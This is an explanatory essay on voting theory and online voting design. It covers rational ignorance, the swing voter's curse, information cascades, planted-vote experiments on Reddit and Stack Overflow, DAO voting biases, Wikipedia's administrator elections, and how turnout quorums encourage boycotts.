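Condorcet's formula treats p, each voter's chance of being right, as fixed while the crowd grows. In practice p probably falls, because each voter in a larger crowd has less reason to study the question. The economist Anthony Downs made this argument in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), and people now call it rational ignorance. A well-informed electorate benefits every voter, including those who learned nothing, and one voter can't produce that benefit alone, so Downs concluded that "the individual is motivated to shirk his share of the costs".

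The incentive to read up before voting can be small. Suppose 1,000 other people are voting on two options and each is equally likely to choose either one. Your ballot decides the result only if they split 500 to 500, which happens about one time in 40. If half an hour of reading would raise your accuracy from 50% to 70%, it would raise the chance of the right result by 0.2 × 1/40, or half a percentage point. If the right result is worth ten hours of your time, the expected benefit of that reading is worth three minutes.

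That is close to the best case for reading. If the other voters favour one side by 55% to 45%, an exact tie happens about once in 6,000 votes, and reading gains you about a second.

In the model in Martinelli's *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2003), each voter learns very little, but the election result can still be better than a coin toss. Downs's conclusion that elections fail to express what people really want therefore does not automatically follow from voters being poorly informed.

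In the model, some voters are partisans who always support the same side, and the others want whichever option is better. Each of the others can buy private evidence that is right with probability ½ + x. The voter chooses x and pays C(x), which rises with x. These voters compare the cost of slightly better evidence with its benefit, which is the value of the right result multiplied by the chance that their vote decides it.

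As the number of voters N grows, the chance that one vote decides the result shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so x shrinks too. The random part of the vote grows in proportion to √N, while the expected lead of the better option is about 2 × x × N. The crowd therefore stays better than a coin toss as long as x shrinks no faster than 1/√N. Whether x shrinks faster than that depends on how much effort it takes to get the first bit of evidence, as these examples show. They assume that the right result is worth 1 unit and that there are few partisans.

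| Cost of evidence | How x shrinks as N grows | Majority's accuracy in a very large vote |
|---|---|---|
| x^1.5 | like 1/N | approaches 50% |
| x² | like 1/√N | approaches about 74% |
| x³ | like 1/N^¼ | approaches 100% |

Suppose that raising a voter's chance of being right from 1/2 to 1/2 + x takes effort x². With 1,001 voters, each is right about 51% of the time and the majority about 74% of the time. With 100,001 voters, each is right only 50.1% of the time, but the majority is still right about 74% of the time. If the effort curve instead starts with a positive slope, so that even the smallest improvement takes effort in proportion to its size, voters in a large enough electorate gather no evidence and the result is a coin toss.

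Martinelli thinks the favourable cases are plausible because people pick up political information in everyday life, and paying slightly more attention takes almost no effort. This is less convincing for a proposal to change some code. Someone who can't read the code can easily learn about it only from the proposal's title or from what other people say. Everybody sees those same sources, but Martinelli's result requires each voter's evidence to be private and independent. The model also predicts that large votes will nearly always be close, and many real ones are not.

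### When uninformed voters should abstain

Voters who know little can also abstain and leave the decision to people who know more. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) showed that this can be the best choice even when voting takes no effort and the voter has a strong opinion.

In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that is better only if it is cheap. Everyone believes there is a 90% chance that it is expensive. At least one voter knows the true cost, but nobody knows how many do. It seems obvious that the uninformed should vote for the status quo.

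Suppose all the uninformed voters vote for the status quo. If the alternative is expensive, the informed voters do too, and the status quo wins unanimously, so no single ballot matters. An uninformed voter's ballot can change the result only if somebody has voted for the alternative, which happens only if it is cheap and therefore the better option. So an uninformed vote for the status quo can only change the result for the worse. But the uninformed can't all vote for the alternative either, because as far as they know it is probably the worse option.

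The solution is for all the uninformed voters to abstain. An uninformed voter who votes anyway can then affect the result only if there is exactly one informed voter, and only by voting against that person. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this the swing voter's curse, a swing voter being one whose ballot decides the result. In their fuller model, which includes partisans, large electorates almost always choose the option a fully informed electorate would have chosen, even though a substantial share of voters abstains.

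People who know something may also do better to abstain. In *Aggregating Information by Voting*, McMurray (2013) studied voters whose information varies in quality and found that some of those with useful information abstain as well. Their votes can make a small group less accurate. One expert who is right 80% of the time chooses better alone than with two people who are right 55% of the time, because a majority vote among the three is right only about 70% of the time. With more of the weaker voters, the result changes. If they vote independently, a majority vote among about 70 of them is as accurate as the expert, and one among 1,001 is far more accurate.

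Feddersen and Pesendorfer point to the 1994 elections in Illinois, where 3,106,566 people voted for governor and 2,144,200 voted on an amendment to the state constitution. At least 31% of those who chose a governor left the amendment blank. These voters were already at the polls, and the amendment came first on the ballot, so neither travel nor fatigue explains the blanks well. The figures fit the swing voter's curse, but they also fit voters who had no opinion about the amendment.

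### Laboratory tests

An experiment can separate these explanations because the researchers decide who knows what. For *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections* (2007), Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey ran four sessions with students at New York University, three with 21 voters and one with 17. In each session, participants voted 30 times on which of two jars was the right one. Before each vote, every participant had a one-in-four chance of seeing a coloured ball that revealed the answer. They could then vote for either jar or abstain, and voting was free. Participants made 2,400 decisions in total.

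Informed participants voted for the right jar 99% of the time. When there were no partisans, between 83% and 88% of the uninformed abstained, and the group chose correctly in 98% to 100% of votes. In some sessions, participants knew that one jar had a 5/9 chance of being right. An uninformed participant who ignored the other voters would have picked that jar, but only 10% did, and 88% abstained.

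The researchers also held votes in which 6 or 12 extra ballots always went to the first jar, as if from partisans. Theory predicts that many uninformed voters will then vote for the second jar to offset the partisans and let the informed voters decide the result. Many participants did this. With 12 partisan votes, between 48% and 76% of the uninformed chose the second jar, but 10% to 21% voted for the first, making the imbalance worse. The right jar won less than half the time when both jars were equally likely, and about 70% of the time when the first was slightly likelier. If participants had followed the theory exactly, the right jar would have won at least 84% of the time in every version. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reported similar results in smaller groups.

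These participants knew exactly how likely others were to have the answer, and they knew that they themselves did not have it. Results differ when participants have to buy their information. In *The curse of uninformed voting*, Großer and Seebauer (2013) let members of groups of three or seven pay for an imperfect hint before a majority vote. Uninformed voting was common even when people could abstain, and the groups often chose badly. When everyone had to vote, participants bought the hint more often, which partly made up for the lack of abstention.

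*Ignorance and bias in collective decisions* (Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues, 2017), a similar experiment, also found that many committee members voted without information. Those who voted uninformed were also less likely to buy information. Perhaps people with a hunch don't feel uninformed, so they see no need to pay for a hint or to abstain. An online voter who likes a title probably doesn't feel uninformed either.

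### Do free ballots end abstention?

In the theory of the swing voter's curse, uninformed people abstain even when voting is free, because they expect their votes to do harm. Participants in the jar experiment also abstained in large numbers when voting was free. The worry about one-click voting therefore needs some basis other than how easy it is to click.

One concern is that abstaining makes sense only for people who want the right result. The *Jury Theorems* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another motive for voting, the wish to express an opinion. In a large group, the chance of deciding the result is so small that even a slight pleasure in voting outweighs any concern for the outcome. People who enjoy the joke in a title can give it a thumbs-up with almost no effort.

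Voters who leave most of a long list blank are abstaining on those proposals, and the effect on accuracy depends on which ones they skip. If they skip the proposals they don't understand, the informed voters decide those. If they skip the ones with dull titles and vote for the ones with striking titles, they add biased votes where titles have the most influence. The Reddit figures point towards the second pattern, although the study did not measure how many posts its users saw and decided not to vote on.

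A site can make abstaining easier. *The Case for Nil Votes*, by Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro, tested ballots with an explicit option to vote for nothing. In its pen-and-paper experiment, the option reduced the number of uninformed and invalid votes, whether or not voting was compulsory. On OpenChaos, people who had read a proposal but felt unable to judge it had no way to record that. A "can't judge" button would be easy to add, but it would only help with voters who realise they can't judge, and would do little about people voting as a joke.

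### Questions without a right answer

This approach depends on a correct answer existing before the vote. Whether a change to a website will crash it, slow it down or leak passwords is a matter of fact, but the choice of a dark colour scheme is mostly a matter of taste, so a majority can't be right or wrong about it in Condorcet's sense. According to *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), voting at least partly combines preferences instead of information when no correct decision exists. The economist Duncan Black, who revived Condorcet's work in 1958, rejected the idea that elections have an independent standard of correctness.

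Many proposals involve both fact and preference. Rewriting a program in Rust might make it faster, which anyone can test, and might also make it more fun to work on, which depends on who is working on it. People who vote for the rewrite as a joke may be voting honestly for what would amuse them, while the maintainer wanted to know what would improve the project. People often disagree about whether a crowd chose badly because they disagree about which question it was answering.

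A version of the jury theorem also applies to matters of taste, because people can be mistaken about what they will like. Suppose 600 of a website's 1,000 users would be happier with weekly changes and 400 with daily ones, and each user correctly predicts their own preference 60% of the time. On average, weekly changes get 600 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.4 = 520 votes, and they win about 90% of the time. The vote usually picks what suits most users, even though each voter considers only their own preference. But the calculation leaves out how much the 400 would mind, and it assumes that the voters are the people who will use the site.

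## Visible tallies, display order and control of the agenda

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters make mistakes independently of one another. Misleading titles break that assumption, and so does a running count, because later voters can see how earlier ones voted. Most open votes show such a count, and Reddit and GitHub put it right beside the vote button.

### How a herd forms

Suppose voters arrive one at a time to choose between two proposals, one of which is better. Each has a private impression that is right 60% of the time, and each can see all the earlier votes. They vote for whichever proposal looks more likely to be better, and follow their own impression when the evidence is evenly balanced.

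The first voter has only an impression to go on. The second also votes by impression, because even an opposite one would only tie the evidence. Suppose both choose A. A third voter who leans towards B now has two impressions for A and one for B, and votes for A. The fourth can work out that the third would have chosen A in any case, so learns nothing from that vote and also chooses A. From then on every vote goes to A, whatever the voters privately think. Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee published a theory of it in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another the same year.

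The first two voters agree on the better proposal 36% of the time and on the worse one 16% of the time. Otherwise they split and the next two start afresh. The crowd therefore settles on the better proposal in 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of cases, and adding more voters hardly changes this. If 1,001 people with equally accurate impressions voted without seeing the count, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

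Early votes have far more influence than late ones. The crowd ends up right 88% of the time when the first voter is right, but only 42% of the time when the first voter is wrong. The thousandth voter's impression almost never matters. Planting a first vote for the worse proposal raises its chance of winning from 31% to 58%.

Real voters don't calculate like this. Some ignore the count, so their votes add fresh evidence and can reduce a mistaken lead. Others copy earlier votes because they enjoy joining in. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is in practice.

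### Planted votes

A high score that keeps rising does not prove herding, since good comments also attract votes. In *Social influence bias*, published in *Science* in 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor therefore randomly gave new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a news site resembling Reddit, according to MIT News.

A planted upvote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. A planted downvote had no lasting effect, because some readers added downvotes while others upvoted to correct it, and the two reactions cancelled out. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that planted votes led more people to vote, but as far as the team could tell, these were the same kinds of readers as before, who had become more favourable.

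The site listed comments by time, so a planted upvote could not move a comment up the page, but on Reddit it can. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) repeated the experiment there with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. Posts with a planted upvote finished 11% higher, and those with a planted downvote 5% lower. A planted upvote had no clear effect on the average final score of comments, but a planted downvote cut it by 37%. Later votes did not make up the loss, probably because Reddit sorts comments by score and fewer people saw the downvoted ones. A few very popular posts dominate averages like these, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

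An effect of 11% or 25% wouldn't have overturned the 330-vote margin in OpenChaos's second week, but it could decide a closer contest. If two proposals are heading for 100 and 115 votes, a 25% boost to the weaker one puts it ahead.

### Eight histories of the same market

Experiments with planted votes show that early support matters, but not whether it changes which option wins. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running the same contest several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. One group saw no download counts. The others joined one of eight "worlds", where every song started with zero downloads, and saw only the counts from their own world.

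The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs, judged by downloads in the group without counts, rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a randomly ordered grid. In the second, they appeared in a column with the most downloaded at the top, and both the gap between hits and flops and the differences between worlds grew.

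OpenChaos held its first vote only once, so nobody can tell from that one result how much of it was luck. Eight copies of the site, with the same choices and similar visitors, might well have merged different proposals.

Crowds correct some of these errors. In a later version of the experiment, Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd astray*, showed 12,207 participants inverted popularity figures, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best ones eventually recovered. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, compared the first and second halves of each world's downloads in the 2006 data. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later downloads matched the independent group's ranking more closely. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the random grid,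 and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the sorted list.

Correction was slower and less complete when the list was sorted. With sorting, the choices of the first 30 people predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to the independent group did. A weekly vote may close before later voters have corrected the effect of the first day's votes.

Some errors never correct themselves. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, modelled people who see an average rating before giving their own. Each reports a mixture of the two:

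reported rating = λ × displayed average + (1 − λ) × own opinion

Let λ be the weight a voter gives to the displayed average rather than to their own opinion. If λ is unrelated to voters' opinions, the displayed average returns to the true average, whatever the early votes were. But suppose half the voters would give a proposal 1 and ignore the average (λ = 0), while the other half would give it 0 but move halfway towards the average (λ = ½). The displayed average x then settles where x = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½x, which gives x = ⅔. The true average is ½, and adding more voters doesn't correct this.

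The average can also settle at more than one value, but only if people defer to it more when it is further from their own view, perhaps because they think they must have missed something. In the extreme case, critics copy a displayed average of 1 and fans copy a displayed average of 0, so everyone after the first rater gives the same rating as the first. If people instead trust the average less when it is far from their own view, it can settle at only one value in the model, and a few early fake ratings have no permanent effect.

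Researchers have also repeated these experiments with language models instead of people, and the results depend heavily on the set-up. Hashemi and colleagues used 13 models to simulate 168,480 users, who chose among 48 newly generated songs by title and lyrics. When the songs were in random order, visible counts pulled the simulated users' choices about nine times as far from independent judgement as they had pulled people's, and four times as far when the list was sorted. More capable models herded less, but the errors did not reliably shrink over time. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), by contrast, simulated readers upvoted a comment every time, whether it started at 0, +1 or −1, so the first vote did not affect later ones. Site owners who want to know how a visible tally affects voters should probably test it with people.

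### When votes decide what people see

Sorting a list by votes can produce runaway winners even if voters don't copy each other. Suppose every visitor reads the top proposal and only 40% scroll down to the next one. Proposal A is on top because it is one vote ahead of B. If half the people who read a proposal upvote it, the next 1,000 visitors give A 500 votes and B 200. Even if B were so much better that 80% of its readers upvoted it, it would get only 320 votes and still lose. Ranking by votes per reader would put B first, but the site would have to record who had read what, and a proposal with one reader and one upvote would score 100%.

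For *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, rotating the same ten posts through different positions, and asked which ones they wanted to read. Moving a post from the top to ranks 6–10 cut the odds that people chose it by about 40%, though participants rarely named position as a reason. Hiding the vote and comment counts made no significant difference. The result suggests that the order of a list can affect choices even when visible counts don't. However, all ten posts were already popular, so the counts gave little indication of which was better, and participants were choosing what to read rather than voting.

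Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also uses votes to rank what people see. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, gave randomly chosen new questions one or two anonymous upvotes and analysed 22,856 questions. Among questions without an answer at the start, an upvote raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points. Upvoted questions also drew about 12 more views on average than the others, which averaged 75, and their later vote scores were about 0.2 higher. A second upvote had no detectable additional effect.

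If visibility brings votes, people can win votes by making rivals less visible. The user who pushed older proposals off the OpenChaos ballot page with 30 copies of one proposal was also controlling the agenda, since people can't vote for a proposal they never see. Unlike McKelvey's agenda-setter, who had to know everyone's preferences to steer a chain of majority votes, this user didn't need to know anything about the voters.

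Sorting by votes blocks that attack because junk without votes sinks to the bottom, but new proposals sink too. Random order gives new proposals a chance but makes flooding effective again. With 40 real proposals and visitors who each read ten at random, each proposal reaches 25% of visitors. Adding 160 junk proposals cuts that to 5%. A limit on proposals per account helps only if accounts are hard to get.

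### When the proposer writes the ballot

Members of a DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) govern a shared fund or a piece of software by voting, usually with votes weighted by the digital tokens they hold. Many DAOs vote on a site called Snapshot, where the author of a proposal writes the options, sets their order and may vote. By default, everyone can see the author's vote and the running tally.

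Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analysed 127,281 Snapshot proposals and about 51 million votes from October 2020 to November 2023. They estimated that, with other features held fixed, an option the proposal's author voted for received a share of the voting power cast 58.8 percentage points higher than one the author did not choose. Approving options received 27.1 points more, and options listed first received 7.7 points more than those listed second.

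Some of the author's advantage comes from the author's own tokens. In proposals where both the author and other people voted, removing the author's tokens cut the advantage by about a third, from 45.6 points to 29.7. The remaining advantage was 42.4 points when the author's choice was at the top of the list and 17.6 when it was lower down. In the largest DAOs, the full advantage was only 27 to 33 points, as one would expect if people rely on the author more when they have less reason to study the question.

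But the data don't show that the author's vote persuaded anyone. Suppose members are choosing between two logos and 80% prefer the blue one. An author with typical tastes also votes for blue 80% of the time. Over many such proposals, the author's choice wins by 60 points 80% of the time and loses by 60 points 20% of the time, so it leads by 36 points on average even if no voter looks at the author's vote. The approval figure has a similar problem, because authors often test ideas in forums and drop the unpopular ones before a formal vote.

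Balietti and colleagues ruled out the possibility that proposal authors wait to see which option is winning. In proposals with at least ten voters, the author voted first 54% of the time, and typically before anyone else had cast voting power. Authors may still have learned the members' views from earlier discussion. An experiment that hid the author's vote on a random half of proposals would separate persuasion from shared taste, and one that shuffled the options would measure the effect of order directly.

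### Hidden tallies, random order and secret ballots

Hiding the tally until voting closes removes the running count that voters herd around. It also makes tactical downvoting harder, because a voter can't tell when a rival is one point ahead. Few DAOs do it. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) lists only Illuvium among the DAOs it covers, which encrypts votes until voting ends. The paper also cites work by Austgen and colleagues showing that private voting reduces herding behind influential members.

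Hiding the tally in an open vote takes away people's chance to notice and respond when bots pour votes into a harmful proposal an hour before the deadline. But partial counts can mislead. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats published studies, confirmed that people are more likely to suspect fraud when the eventual winner of an election takes the lead late in the count than when the winner leads from early on.

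Random order addresses the effect of position but leaves the tallies visible. The first version of the 2006 music experiment used random positions, and social influence still made the results less predictable. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order gave the least biased ratings but showed readers many dull posts. That drawback doesn't matter for a ballot of three options, but it is probably too serious for a feed of thousands of posts. A site could still show each new post to a random sample of readers before ranking it.

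Unlike a hidden tally, a secret ballot conceals how each person voted even after voting closes. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) notes that Snapshot's privacy option lasts only while voting is open. Permanent secrecy protects voters from pressure, but it also hides how representatives vote. Many token holders delegate their votes, and *Kite* (2025), a design for private delegation, includes a public-voting option so that people can check their delegate's record.

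### Wikipedia's two ways of choosing administrators

Wikipedia has used both public and secret votes to choose administrators, who are volunteers with extra technical powers on the site. From 2003 to 2024, the only way to become an administrator on the English Wikipedia was a "request for adminship", in which editors publicly supported or opposed a candidate and gave reasons. *Uncovering the Social Dynamics of Online Elections* (Lee, Cabunducan and colleagues, 2012) studied this process as a social network and found that voters' connections influenced whether and how they voted.

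Wikipedia editors held a trial administrator election by secret ballot in October 2024 and later began holding such elections regularly. Candidates may still choose the open request process instead, and Wikipedia's administrator elections page compares the two.

| | Request for adminship | Administrator election |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot | Public | Secret |
| Discussion | 7 days, during the vote | 5 days, before the vote |
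| To pass | Consensus, usually at 65–75% support | 70% support |
| Timing | Any time | Every five months |

The aim was to make the process less unpleasant for candidates, and less herding would be a by-product. Requests had fallen from 920 in 2007 to 36 in 2016 and then to about 23 a year, according to Wikipedia's administrator election page.

In a public vote, later voters may change their minds because an early opponent linked to evidence that a candidate mistreated somebody, and a good process should let them learn this way. They may also herd, opposing a candidate because 20 others already have. The new design keeps the exchange of evidence and removes the visible count. According to Wikipedia's October 2024 administrator elections page, editors in the trial's discussion phase could share what they knew about a candidate but were not supposed to say how they would vote. Discussion then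 closed for the seven days of voting. Well-known editors can still sway others by publishing unofficial voter guides.

Secrecy also changes how Wikipedia decides who has passed. In the public process, somebody can weigh the arguments when support falls between 65% and 75%, so a candidate with 68% may pass and one with 72% may fail. A secret ballot gives no arguments to weigh, so the result has to depend on a fixed threshold, under which 68% fails and 72% passes.

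Comparing pass rates would not show how much of any difference comes from secrecy, because the timing, discussion rules and pass mark changed along with the ballot. Candidates who expect a rough public hearing also have a reason to choose the election. Randomly assigning willing candidates to the two routes would remove this self-selection, and using the same pass mark and discussion rules for both would remove much of the effect of the other changes.

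## Turnout quorums and the incentive to stay away

The voting rules described so far depend only on the ballots cast. Many referendums, clubs and online communities also require a minimum turnout, so that a handful of voters can't decide something for everybody.

A turnout quorum is a minimum number or share of eligible voters who must take part for the result to count. An approval quorum is a minimum number or share of all eligible voters who must vote yes. Under either rule, a proposal also needs more yes votes than no votes. If it misses the quorum, the status quo usually stays in force. Italy, Poland and Portugal require half of all eligible voters to take part in a referendum, while Switzerland has no quorum (Pauly, 2013, *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness*). Denmark changes its constitution only if 40% of the electorate votes yes (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko,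 2023, *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*).

Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, describe three reasons people give for having a quorum. A decision may lack legitimacy if few people took part. The people who voted may differ from those who stayed away, so that an active minority defeats what most citizens want. Some changes, such as a transfer of sovereignty, seem to call for broad support across society.

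A turnout quorum does little to ensure that voters represent the whole community. Suppose 500 members of a 10,000-member community vote. If they were a random sample, the result would usually be within about 4 percentage points of the whole community's opinion, even though turnout was only 5%. If one side had organised them to vote, the result could be far off, and the same could happen with 40% turnout.

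### How a no vote can pass a proposal

Suppose 100 people are eligible to vote and the turnout quorum is 40. If 30 vote yes and 9 vote no, the proposal fails because only 39 people voted. If a tenth opponent also votes no, that vote brings turnout to 40 and the proposal passes, 30 to 10.

Suppose there are 15 opponents. If they all vote, the proposal passes 30 to 15. If six or more of them don't vote, turnout is at most 39, which is below the quorum, and the proposal fails.

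An approval quorum of 25 removes both effects. With 30 yes votes, the proposal passes unless at least 30 people vote no, so an opponent who votes can only help their own side. The table compares the two rules.

| Yes | No | Turnout quorum of 40 | Approval quorum of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | Fails | Passes |
| 30 | 10 | Passes | Passes |
| 30 | 15 | Passes | Passes |
| 39 | 0 | Fails | Passes |
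| 21 | 19 | Passes | Fails |

Under the turnout quorum, the number of yes votes a proposal needs depends on how many opponents vote. If none do, it needs 40, so it fails with 39, but if 19 opponents vote, it passes with only 21.

Staying away can also backfire if only some opponents do it. Suppose 35 people favour the proposal and 45 oppose it. The opponents win 45 to 35 if they all vote, and they also win if they all stay at home, because 35 votes fall short of the quorum. But if 25 of them stay at home and 20 vote, the turnout of 55 meets the quorum and the proposal passes 35 to 20, even though more people oppose it than favour it. Opponents therefore have to guess what everybody else will do. Pauly lists this as a disadvantage of turnout quorums, along with the fact that nobody can tell afterwards how many absentees were opponents and how many didn't care.

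### The no-show paradox

In 1983 Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams coined the term "no-show paradox" for cases in which voters rank several candidates and one voter gets a better result by staying at home than by voting honestly. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that with at least four candidates and 25 voters, the paradox can occur under every rule that always elects a candidate who beats each of the others one-on-one.

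Moulin's theorem does not cover yes-or-no questions, and under simple majority rule between two options, nobody ever gains by staying away. A turnout quorum therefore introduces the paradox into votes that would otherwise be free of it.

Pauly worked out which quorum rules avoid it when missing the quorum simply leaves the status quo in place. The result concerns rules that treat all voters alike, pass any proposal that everybody votes for, and never pass one without more yes votes than no votes. Pauly adds two conditions:

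- Honest voting never backfires: an extra yes vote can't make a passing proposal fail, and an extra no vote can't make a failing one pass.
- If a proposal fails despite having more yes votes than no votes, it also fails with fewer votes on either side. In other words, a majority can fail only because too few people voted.

Approval quorums are the only rules that meet all these conditions, counting simple majority rule as an approval quorum of one vote. Let q be the smallest number of yes votes with which any proposal passes, and suppose one passes with q yes votes and r no votes. By the first condition, it would still pass with more yes votes or fewer no votes. Now take a proposal with a majority, at least q yes votes, and more than r no votes. If it failed, then by the second condition the proposal with q yes votes and r no votes would fail too, but that one passes. So every proposal with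 a majority and at least q yes votes passes, and no proposal with fewer than q yes votes does.

Pauly's theorem does not cover every rule that avoids the paradox. Under a two-thirds supermajority, a no vote always counts against the proposal, so opponents have no reason to stay away. The theorem excludes this rule because it is not a quorum in the sense of the second condition, since a proposal with 60 yes votes fails against 40 no votes but passes against 20. The theorem also excludes a rejection quorum, under which a proposal fails if a set number of people vote against it, even if more vote in favour. An organisation that wants to avoid the paradox can therefore choose an approval quorum, a supermajority or a rejection quorum.

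### When a campaign gives up

The example with 100 voters took the number of supporters as given. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models campaigns that can change how many supporters vote. One party supports a reform and the other supports the status quo. Neither knows how many people are on its side, and every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Each party decides how much to spend on getting its own supporters to vote, and each extra unit of spending brings out fewer people than the last.

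In their numerical example, winning is worth 4 units to a party, and a party that spends x gets a share 1 − e^(−x) of its supporters to vote. The table shows the outcome when each party's spending is the best reply to the other's.

| Turnout quorum | Status quo party spends | Reform party spends | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
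| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Without a quorum, both parties spend the same amount and half of each side's supporters vote. With a quorum of 25%, the status quo party does better by spending nothing and hoping for low turnout. The reform party's spending gets 62% of its supporters to vote, which is enough to reach the quorum if more than about 41% of the population supports the reform. Without the quorum, the reform would need the support of more than half. The quorum therefore makes the reform more likely to pass, but the status quo party accepts this because it saves the cost of a campaign.

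With a quorum of 40%, expected turnout is 35%, although 50% would have voted if there had been no quorum. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox. They conclude that an organisation hoping for a given turnout should set its quorum at less than half that level. In the numerical example, the right quorum for a target turnout t is

quorum = [2t + (1 − t) × ln(1 − t)] / 4

which gives 12% for a target of 40%. The exact figure depends on how well spending turns into votes, so it is only an illustration. The "less than half" result holds for a wide range of spending curves.

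### When a boycott helps the other side

Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, also found that quorums can work against the status quo. In their model, which has no parties, people vote if their ballot is likely enough to change the result to be worth the trouble.

*Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2013) shows how this happens with an example of nine voters and a turnout quorum of four. Each voter has a 4/9 chance of favouring change, so the opponents of change are usually the larger group. The model has several equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. In one, more than 80% of each group votes. In another, every supporter votes and every opponent stays at home.

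In the second pattern, no opponent could stop the change by voting alone. With four or more supporters, the proposal would pass anyway. With exactly three, the opponent's vote would raise turnout to four and the proposal would pass 3 to 1. So the opponents all stay away, and the proposal passes whenever at least four of the nine people favour it, which happens 63% of the time. If everybody voted, it would pass only 37% of the time. The opponents would do better if they all turned up, but they would have to agree to do so.

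Boycotts can also undermine the secret ballot, because anyone seen at a polling station reveals their opinion if only one side votes. In 2005 the Catholic Church called for a boycott of an Italian referendum on fertility treatment and embryo research. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg quote a woman from Capranica, a town of 6,000, who complained that the local church had organised volunteers to intimidate people out of voting.

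### Referendums with quorums

Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, estimated that a turnout quorum raises abstention by more than ten percentage points. They analysed all referendums held from 1970 to 2007 in the countries that belonged to the European Union when they wrote, and found no such effect for approval quorums.

The comparison has weaknesses, and the 2013 paper with Vanberg lists some of them. Countries choose their own quorums, perhaps for reasons that also affect turnout. The data show totals, not individual decisions, and nobody knows what the absentees wanted.

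Italy's results are roughly what one would expect if opponents were staying at home. The first four columns of the table come from Herrera and Mattozzi, and the last is turnout multiplied by the yes share.

| Year | Subject | Turnout | Yes share of votes | Yes votes as a share of the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Hunting | 43.4% | 92.2% | 40% |
| 1991 | Preference votes | 62.5% | 95.6% | 60% |
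| 1999 | Seats allocated by proportional representation | 49.6% | 91.5% | 45% |
| 2005 | Stem cell research | 25.6% | 88% | 23% |

The 1999 referendum fell short of its turnout quorum by 0.4% of the electorate. If that many more people had voted, all of them against, the proposal would have passed by about ten to one. The votes cast would have met an approval quorum of 25%, but more opponents would probably have voted under that rule.

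These results do not prove that opponents boycotted the votes, because Yes shares above 85% would also appear if only supporters cared about the question. The 2005 referendum is a clearer case because the Church openly asked people to stay away.

Boycotters in Italy have a large advantage because everyone who would have stayed at home anyway counts on their side. Suppose 40% of the electorate would not vote whatever the question. If just over 10% of the electorate then boycotts the vote, turnout drops below 50% and the vote is void, even if all the remaining voters are in favour.

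In June 2025 Italians voted on five proposals, four on labour law and one to halve the residence period required for citizenship. Close to 90% of voters supported the labour proposals and about 65% supported the citizenship proposal, but all five failed because turnout was about 30%, 20 points short of the quorum. The prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who opposed the changes, went to a polling station but did not take a ballot paper. Given the size of the shortfall, the proposals might well have missed the quorum even without a boycott.

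From 1997, Oregon required 50% turnout for local votes on property taxes. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a study by Stephanie Foley for the League of Oregon Cities, which found that 141 of 1,117 measures failed because of this rule. About 80% of the failed measures had turnout above 40%. Half would have passed if just enough extra people had voted no to reach the quorum. For example, if 27% of the electorate votes yes and 18% votes no, a measure fails at 45% turnout, but it passes 27 to 23 if another 5% vote no.

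Taiwan has tried both kinds of quorum, first requiring half the electorate to take part in a referendum and now requiring a quarter to vote yes. In August 2025 about 4.3 million people voted to restart the Maanshan nuclear power plant and about 1.5 million voted against. The proposal won 74% of the votes but failed, because a quarter of the electorate was about 5 million. Under the old rule, opponents who voted could have helped the proposal pass by raising turnout. The new rule removed that risk, but opponents still had little reason to vote if they expected fewer than 5 million yes votes.

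### Laboratory experiments

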